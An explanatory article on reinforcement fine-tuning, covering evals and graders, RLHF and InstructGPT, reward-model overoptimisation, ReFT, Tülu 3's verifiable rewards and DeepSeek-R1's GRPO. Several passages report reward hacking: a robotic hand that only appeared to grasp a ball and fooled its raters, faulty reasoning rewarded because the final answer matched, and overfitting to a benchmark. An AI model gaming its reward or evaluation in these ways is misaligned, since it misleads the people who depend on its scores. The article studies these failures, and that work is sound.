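# Reinforcement fine-tuning and the move from testing language models to tuning them

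## Testing a language model and tuning one

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a capable language model to a particular job. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In most cases, developers first built the scoring tools to measure how good a model is, and RFT uses the same scores to change the model.

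### Why one prompt gives many answers

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so a user can influence the output only through the prompt, the text given to the model.

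The computation ends in a list of probabilities, and the software then picks a token from the list, a step called sampling. Suppose a user gives a model a software contract and asks when it renews. The contract began on 1 March 2025, runs for twenty-four months, and renews automatically unless one party gives sixty days' notice. At the point where the date begins, the model might put a probability of 0.8 on a token that leads to the right answer, 1 March 2027, and 0.2 on one that leads to 31 December 2026, the last day for giving notice. About two in ten answers to the same prompt will be wrong. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. Halving it from its standard value of 1 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

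Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

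Such differences can change the test score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can change with the number of prompts processed together, the number of processors and the processor's version. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the later working.

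Ordinary software is mostly deterministic, and its testing methods depend on that. *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, a developer guide from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, contrasts such software with generative AI. A conventional function returns the same value for the same input, so a test of it passes or fails, and a new failure means that somebody broke something. Some functions are exceptions, such as those that generate random identifiers, but they sit at the edge of the program, and a tester can swap in a fake that always returns the same identifier. Nobody can do that with a language model when the model's output is the thing under test, so the developer measures a rate instead. The AI Alliance's *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications* gives the example of a model that scores 85% on a mathematics test. Whether that is good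 enough depends on the application.

A rate also has a margin of error. Suppose a model finds the right renewal date in 170 of 200 contracts, or 85%. If the 200 are a random sample of a company's files, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The rate over all the files could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better.

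### The parts of an eval

Developers call a repeatable test of this kind an eval. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single problem with specified inputs and a criterion for success. In the contract eval, each task consists of one contract, an instruction to return the renewal date in the form year-month-day, and a reference answer that the model does not see, here 2027-03-01. Software called the harness sends the tasks to the model, runs each one as many times as the developer wants, records everything and adds up the results. The grader turns each answer into a score.

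For the contract task, the grader can be a single line of code. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a "string check" that returns 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Other graders measure how closely a passage resembles a reference text, run the developer's own scoring program, or ask a second language model for a mark. These can give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a date with the right month and year but the wrong day. Programs are fast and consistent, but they can't check every kind of answer. Grading a summary of the whole contract takes either a language model, whose marks vary and need to be compared with human marks, or a human expert, who is slow and expensive.

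Success over repeated attempts can be measured in different ways. If a model has a 75% chance of success on a task, as in Anthropic's example, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. The 42% matters to a company that feeds renewal dates into its calendar without checking them, because it needs every attempt to succeed. Researchers more often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) tested a small model on 441 hard geometry problems. It was right in 24.2% of single attempts, and its pass@16 was 68.9%. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, its pass@16 would have been almost 99%. The 24.2% is therefore an average over problems of widely varying difficulty, from some the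 model solves often to a large group it did not solve once in sixteen attempts.

Graders can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. An exact string check gives "1 March 2027" a score of 0 when the reference answer is "2027-03-01", the same date. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. Some instructions were also ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around it, the model scored 95%.

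The opposite mistake, accepting faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct, is harder to see because the score looks fine. A model that ignores the length of the contract and always adds two years to the start date will pass every task in which the contract happens to run for two years. Yue and Qu looked for something similar in their geometry results. They picked one correct-answer solution from the model for each of 195 problems and had a stronger model judge whether the given facts supported the reasoning. The judge accepted 12 of them. The sample was not random, and the judge could itself be wrong, although a second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed. Even with a generous allowance for error, a grader that checks only the final number was passing many solutions with faulty reasoning.

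### Training, validation and held-out test

A developer who tunes a model needs to divide the contracts into separate sets. With 1,000 contracts, the developer might use 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for a final test. During training, the model's weights change in response to its attempts at the training set. A high score on that set is weak evidence that the model will do well on other contracts, since it may have learned the peculiarities of those 700.

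The developer uses the validation set to choose among copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. Training can run for hundreds of steps, and more training does not always give a better model, so the developer scores the checkpoints on contracts outside the training set. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents a tuning service that saved a checkpoint at every validation step and kept the three with the highest average validation score.

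The validation score of a checkpoint chosen for scoring highest is too high, even though no weight changed in response to a validation contract. If twenty checkpoints each had a true rate of 85%, their scores on 150 contracts would scatter by about three points either way, and the winner would be whichever was luckiest. If their errors were independent, the winner's score would on average be about five points above its true rate. This is why the last 150 contracts, the held-out test, stay out of both training and selection until the choices are final.

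Developers do not always distinguish between "test" and "validation" sets. In its guide, OpenAI asks for a "training and test dataset", but the sample code submits the second file as the validation file, and OpenAI separately recommends checking a paused model on a held-out test set. If a developer uses a data set to choose the best model, it has served as a validation set, whatever it is called.

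### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

The easiest way to fix the contract model is to improve the prompt. If the model keeps returning the notice deadline, the developer can add a sentence asking for the first day of the renewed term, not the last day for cancelling. This leaves the weights unchanged. The new sentence affects only the requests that contain it, and deleting it restores the old behaviour. A developer who rewrites the prompt until the eval score goes up still needs a held-out test, because the eval tasks were used to choose the prompt. Changing the weights produces a different model that doesn't need the extra sentence, but its behaviour may change on any prompt, including ones unrelated to contracts.

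Every chatbot is the product of many rounds of such changes. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens long according to *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the subject. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

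That further training is post-training, which covers everything done after the text-prediction stage to make a model useful and well behaved. (Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, places "mid-training", a stretch of more specialised text prediction, between the two.) Post-training has usually been the smaller part of the work. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 processor-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, though he expects the share to keep growing. Post-training relies mainly on two methods.

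Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For the contract task, someone collects several hundred contracts and writes the ideal response to each, perhaps with a line of reasoning such as "The term began on 1 March 2025 and lasts twenty-four months, so the renewal date is 2027-03-01." Training then raises the probability of each token in the written responses. The method is simple and good at teaching a format, but somebody has to write the answers. It also rewards matching their wording, so a response that reaches the same date by a different route gets no credit for being right.

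Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores given to its own attempts. The developer supplies the contracts, the reference dates and a grader, but no example responses. The model in training might answer the same contract eight times and get the date right in three. The algorithm makes the three correct responses more likely and the five wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next contract (the account of DeepSeek-R1 covers the arithmetic). Zhou, in a series on post-training for the publisher O'Reilly, describes RL as learning by experimentation and feedback, and SFT as learning by imitation. Lambert points out that SFT adjusts a model one token at a time toward a given text, while RL judges a whole response and also shows the model what to avoid. The drawback of RL is that everything depends on the grader, because it is the only part of the process that carries any information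 about what the developer wanted.

RFT is RL of this kind, applied to a model that has usually been through post-training already, on a task that the developer chooses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same abbreviation for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They had a model write 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, discarded the wrong ones and the near-duplicates, and ran SFT on the rest together with the original examples. For one small model, accuracy rose from 35.9% with ordinary SFT to 41.7%, and pooling the solutions of several models brought it to 49.3%. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains how this method differs from full RL. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning counts a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so the model imitates its successes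 and its failures have no effect. The attempts also all come from the model as it was before this training, whereas in RL the model keeps producing new ones as it changes. In papers on mathematical reasoning, "RFT" may refer to either method.

### When the test becomes the target

When an eval is used only for measurement, a flaw in it can mislead people about the model but doesn't change the model. A model that adds two years to the start date instead of reading the contract might pass 60% of the tasks, and at worst the developer overestimates the model. In RFT, the same flaw changes the model's weights. If most of the training contracts run for two years, the grader rewards the shortcut nearly as much as reading the contract, so training reinforces the shortcut too.

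Economists and social scientists knew the general problem long before language models. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Lambert applies it to the scores used in RL, which can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. Training on the test is still attractive because the test already exists and expresses what the developer wants. The AI Alliance has even asked whether tuning could replace the usual cycle of testing and repair.

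## Human ratings and answer checkers become rewards, 2017 to 2024

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers began using two kinds of evaluation to train models. They started with human comparisons of one output with another, which had long been used to judge models. Later they also used answer checkers, programs that compare a final answer with a known correct one. The models in these experiments are far weaker than those of 2026, so their scores matter only for what they show about the methods.

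### Learning a reward from human choices

By 2017, reinforcement learning could produce strong players of computer games, where the game's score could serve as the reward. Most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to calculate a score from the robot's sensor readings. A person could score each attempt instead, but training took hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, more than a person could practically score.

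They trained a second neural network to predict the human judgements. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The second network, now called a reward model, learned to score clips so that the preferred ones tended to score higher. The reinforcement learning algorithm used those scores as rewards, and people kept comparing new clips during training. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the behaviour. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a scoring formula.

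A reward model is reliable only on behaviour similar to what it was trained on. The algorithm could drift towards behaviour that a fixed reward model overrated, and the new human comparisons corrected this.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI used the same idea to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which became the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

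The first step was SFT, on responses that the contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, the contractors ranked model responses by quality instead of writing their own. They ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) learned to predict which response in each pair the contractors preferred.

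The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights. OpenAI subtracted a KL penalty from the score to keep the language model from moving too far from the model produced in the first step.

### The loss for one pair of answers

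A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Training needs a loss, a quantity that is large when the model's numbers disagree with the human choice. For a pair in which people preferred response w to response l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer w. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

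One of the sample prompts from Ouyang and colleagues asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Suppose that response A is a complete story, response B stops halfway, and the untrained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. If the contractor chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the gap is −1, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, widening the gap in the first case and reversing it in the second. The size of the correction is one minus the predicted probability, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

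The loss depends only on the difference between responses' scores, so adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. Because the scores have no natural zero, OpenAI set one by shifting them until the responses written by its contractors averaged 0.

The resulting model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Contractors agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. When OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors, the models correctly predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 70% of the time.

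### Ratings as both test and reward

OpenAI called the finished models InstructGPT. On test prompts, the contractors preferred the largest one to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the model from the first step in 73%. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Scores fell on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, but mixing some ordinary text prediction into the last step reversed most of the decline.

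The main test therefore used the same kind of judgement, from the same team, that had supplied the reward. A model trained to please 40 people will probably do well when those 40 people grade it. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues took test prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, and had a second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, repeat the comparisons. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which rules out the possibility that the model had only learned the first group's quirks. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, and the researchers caution that the method fits a model to the preferences of particular people, not to "human values" in general.

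The reward model provided the reward in the third step, and the researchers also used it to select the checkpoint in the first. When two of them competed to write the best introductory prompt for the original GPT-3, which served as a baseline, they used the reward model to choose the winner.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a language model is optimal for a given reward and KL penalty, the difference in reward between two answers can be calculated from how much more or less likely the model has become to give each answer since training began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces r_w − r_l in the loss above with this expression, so the human comparisons train the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

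### True quality rises, then falls

A reward model that is right about 70% of the time on ordinary responses may do much worse on the unusual ones that a language model learns to produce during training. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then used 90,000 of the comparisons to train a series of smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy stood for the reward model in ordinary RLHF, and the gold model stood for the people but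 could grade as many responses as the researchers liked.

The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's weights. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score.

To compare runs they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the output from its starting point, and they used the KL divergence. It is the average, over responses from the optimised system, of the logarithm of the system's probability for the response divided by the original model's probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score R, measured from the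 starting model's score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it later. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2 with a gain of 1, and at d = 4 the responses would be no better than at the start. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and falls, but bends more slowly. Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell that quality has begun to fall.

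Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies reached higher peaks and lost quality more slowly afterwards. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The amount of data had a less regular effect than proxy size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for data. A language model five times larger started out better and gained less from the process, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it kept the model from going as far but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

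Two mechanisms explain the curves. The simpler one is noise: if the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly means choosing those whose errors happen to be high. When the gold score and the error are normally distributed and vary by the same amount, each point gained on the proxy brings, on average, half a point on the gold score. This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make quality fall. Quality falls only when optimisation reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

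Individual cases can be irregular, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from the experiment. Among ten responses, the one that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge", with 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Among 100, it was a passage about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

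The rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. But the pothole example also shows that the "gold" model is itself a reward model with faults. The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model. The gap between the gold model and what people want can be just as damaging. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, which Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball, and the people watching approved.

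*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. The fitted curve may also help explain why fresh comparisons helped in 2017. If developers retrain the reward model k times during training, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score should be higher by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it.

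### ReFT: a reward for the right answer

The answer to a mathematics problem is usually already known, and *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this to avoid needing a reward model. The researchers, at ByteDance, first gave a model a few rounds of SFT on worked solutions so that it could solve some problems and format its answers properly. They then trained it with PPO on the same problems. The model wrote its own solutions, and a program extracted each final answer and compared it with the correct one.

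In one of the problems, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, and the model has to work out how much she earned. A solution that ends in 10 gets a reward of 1, one that ends in any other number gets 0.1, and one with no number gets 0. The 0.1 reward gives the model something to learn from before it succeeds, and removing it lowered accuracy by about one point in one test. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point, and without it accuracy dropped to zero.

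The reward raised accuracy without any new training problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama scored 43.6% after SFT alone and 53.3% after ReFT. When it wrote its solutions as short computer programs, the scores were 63.7% and 75.3%. The gains averaged about seven points across three sets of problems, both with and without programs.

Luong and colleagues also tried two ways of training only on the model's correct solutions. The first, close to the rejection-sampling method of Yuan and colleagues, reached 45.1% on GSM8K with solutions written in words and 68.0% with solutions written as programs. The second collected new solutions throughout training, as ReFT does, but did no better, so new solutions alone don't explain ReFT's advantage. ReFT also learned from wrong answers and used the KL penalty, and we can't tell from this comparison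 which of these mattered more.

The weak point was a set of multiple-choice problems with five options, where a random guess is right one time in five. One problem was to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The area is half the product of the diagonals, or 198 square centimetres, which was option C. The model gave the product as 344, halved it to get 172, and still answered C. The checker compared only the letter and gave full marks, so training made that faulty solution more likely.

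When Galactica, the other model in the study, wrote its solutions in words, ReFT improved on SFT by only 0.1 points on these problems. The improvement was 5.2 points on a version without the answer options, where the model had to produce the number itself. CodeLlama gained four to five points on both versions, so the multiple-choice format did not always harm training.

The names ReFT and RFT are easy to confuse. According to *OpenRFT* (2024), ReFT teaches a model to reason, starting from worked solutions, while RFT starts with a model that already reasons.

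### Tülu 3 gives the method a name

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of models, along with their training data and code. The last stage of training rewarded the models for correct answers, and Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. The paper cites earlier work that had used known answers to improve a model's reasoning, beginning with a 2022 method called STaR. Tülu 3 was new in applying a simple version of the idea, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to more than one kind of task as a routine stage in making a general-purpose chatbot.

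The training set had 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 came from the training portion of GSM8K and 7,500 from that of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For both, the checker extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the correct one. The remaining 14,973 prompts each contained an instruction that a program can verify, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. The constraints came from IFEval's list, which was made for a benchmark of instruction following, and each type of constraint had its own checking program. All three sources were thus copies of existing evals, including their graders.

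A correct response earned 10 points, an incorrect one earned 0, and one that ran out of space before finishing lost 10. As in InstructGPT, the training objective subtracted a KL penalty. The only change from RLHF was that a checking program replaced the reward model.

RLVR came after SFT and DPO. The scores after each stage, for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, show how much it contributed:

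| Score (%) | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of 12 evals | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

The gains were real but small, and mostly confined to the skills the checkers tested. DPO had raised the average score much more. The smaller model's 3.3-point rise on GSM8K is the most convincing, since the test has 1,319 problems and a standard error of about one point. The rises on MATH and IFEval are harder to judge, because the researchers chose the final 8B checkpoint for its scores on those two evals. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K or 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other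 tests.

The larger version, with 405 billion parameters, benefited more. Lambert and colleagues used only the MATH problems for it, because it already did well on GSM8K and the IFEval prompts had not helped much in early runs. Its MATH score rose from 59.9% to 67.3% in 75 training steps and was still rising when they ran out of computing time. DPO had earlier lowered the score from 63.4%, so part of the gain was a recovery.

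### Development evals and unseen evals

Lambert and colleagues split their evals into development and unseen sets to see whether gains carried over to different tests of the same skills. They used the development evals as a validation set, to guide decisions about data, methods and checkpoints, and kept the unseen evals as a held-out test. For example, they paired MATH with DeepMind Mathematics, and IFEval with a new test called IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. They had no unseen evals for safety.

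For mathematics, the split supports RLVR and casts doubt on DPO, the stage before it. In the 8B model, DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points but the DeepMind score by only 0.7. RLVR then added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind. The small DeepMind gain from DPO was partly due to formatting. MATH answers often need the typesetting language LaTeX, and the trained models tended to use it on the DeepMind problems too, where it interfered with their working and caused errors in the program that extracted the answers.

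The finished 8B model generalised badly at following instructions, scoring 82.4% on IFEval but 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, which tests new constraints. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval, and other models showed a similar gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 80.6% and 26.1%. But the size of the gap doesn't prove overfitting, because some of the new constraints are plainly harder, such as one that requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

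An experiment with the SFT data provides better evidence. The data included synthetic examples, almost 30,000 of which were built around IFEval's own types of constraint. The 8B model scored 72.8% on IFEval with the synthetic examples and 53.6% without them. On IFEval-OOD, it scored 17.6% with them and 18.0% without them. The examples raised the benchmark score by 19 points but did not improve the wider skill. This happened in SFT, before any reinforcement learning, so the problem came from choosing training data to match a test. RLVR used the same list of constraints.

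### Why researchers turned to checkers, and what checkers cannot score

Answer checkers were attractive partly because they needed less human labor and computing than reward models. InstructGPT needed people to rank responses to 33,000 prompts, and then a second large model to learn from the rankings. GSM8K already had answers, and comparing two numbers takes almost no computing. Reward models were also awkward to develop because, as Lambert and colleagues note, one that does well on tests of reward models does not always produce a better language model. When they replaced DPO with PPO and a reward model, training took about 28 hours on two machines instead of four hours on one, and scores were slightly lower. They used PPO mainly for training with answer checkers.

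The other reason was overoptimisation. A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves responses away from its training data, while a checker applies the same rule to every response. Checkers have loopholes too, as in the rhombus example, but a developer can find out what the rule is and change it, for instance by removing the multiple-choice options, whereas nobody can tell from a reward model's weights why it rewards tornadoes.

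Lambert and colleagues found that training on GSM8K with the checker's reward alone gave better results than adding a reward model's score, which made the results noisier. They tested only one task and one reward model, and mathematics is where reward models are least useful. Reward models still had a role in training with PPO, which needs an additional network to estimate how well an unfinished response will score. RLVR worked best when that network started as a copy of a reward model. GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, does not need this network.

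Overoptimisation also occurred with answer checkers. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty and let the model move further from its starting point, its average score across all the evals usually fell. The GSM8K checker still marked answers correctly, but it covered only one skill, and nothing in the reward penalised the model for getting worse at others.

The larger limitation is that most requests have no answer to check. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the InstructGPT prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on a large collection of public tasks, most of them chosen because a program can grade them. The contractors preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with one version and 79% with the other. Those versions used SFT, so the result doesn't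 bear directly on RLVR, but it suggests that skill at gradable tasks is a poor substitute for skill at what customers ask for.

A program can check that a story has three paragraphs, but not whether it is any good. If the paragraph count is the only reward, three paragraphs of nonsense receive the full reward. Lambert and colleagues found overoptimised responses in some of the training runs that rewarded meeting such constraints. For general conversation, Tülu 3 still relied on comparisons between responses, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of people.

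## How a score changes a model's weights, as DeepSeek-R1 showed in 2025

Rewards from answer checkers raised Tülu 3's scores by a few points at the end of post-training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, whose post-training used only rewards from checking programs. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how the company trained this model and a more polished one, R1. DeepSeek trained both with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that turns the scores of several attempts at one prompt into a small change in the weights.

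### The policy gradient

A grader returns one number for a finished response, and training has to convert it into adjustments to billions of weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, builds the subject around a formula of this shape:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π_θ(o | q)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, q for the prompt and o for a response the model sampled. π_θ(o | q) is the probability that the model gives that response to the prompt. The gradient, ∇, has one entry for each weight, which measures how fast the log probability of the response grows as that weight increases. Moving the weights along the gradient makes the response more likely. The number A, called the advantage, measures how much better the response was than the model's usual attempt. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

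The formula comes from trying to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π_θ(o | q) × r(o) over all possible responses, where r(o) is the reward. Changing the weights affects only the probabilities, so the gradient of the average reward is the sum of r(o) × ∇π_θ(o | q). Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, this sum is the average of r(o) × ∇ log π_θ(o | q) over responses drawn from the model itself. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues call this step the log-derivative trick in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). Nobody can list every possible response, so the software estimates the average from a few that the model generates.

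The trick also lets developers train on an eval's grader without rewriting it. The calculation requires the gradient of the model's probabilities but not of the grader, so the grader can be a string check, a compiler or a person.

The formula uses an advantage instead of the raw reward to reduce noise. Subtracting the same number from every reward makes an estimate from a handful of responses much steadier. It doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 and the extra terms cancel. With raw rewards of 0 and 1, wrong attempts have no effect. Subtracting the average reward gives them a negative advantage if other attempts succeeded, so the update makes them less likely.

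PPO estimates the usual reward with its additional network, which is often about as large as the model in training. Long reasoning makes unfinished responses harder to score, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the *Nature* paper, compared the two methods on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed less memory and tuning.

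### The GRPO objective

A complete attempt by the model in training is called a rollout. For each prompt, GRPO changes the weights to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β D_it }

- G is the number of rollouts for the prompt, and o_i is the i-th rollout, with |o_i| tokens. The sums run over the rollouts i and the tokens t in each.
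- A_i is the advantage of rollout i: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- ρ_it is the probability of token t under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout.
- The clip function replaces ρ_it with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- D_it estimates how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model at that token, and β sets the strength of this KL penalty.

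Developers need the ratio ρ because they generate the rollouts for several updates at once. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each. At the first update, the weights are the ones that produced the rollouts, so every ratio is 1. By the sixteenth, the weights have changed fifteen times, and the ratio corrects for the difference.

Clipping limits how far a single set of rollouts can push the model. With the usual ε of 0.2, once a token in a successful rollout has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, raising its probability further no longer increases J, so the token stops contributing to the update. In a failed rollout, this happens once the token has become 0.8 times as likely as it was. Because of the "min", clipping stops only changes that have passed the limit in the intended direction. If a token in a failed rollout has become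 more likely, the update can still push its probability back down.

For the penalty, DeepSeek used D = x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. D is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a token's probability has doubled, x is 0.5 and D is 0.19. For R1-Zero, the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but didn't keep it close to its starting point.

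### One step with eight rollouts

Suppose a model reads one contract eight times and finds the right renewal date twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Tülu 3's rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

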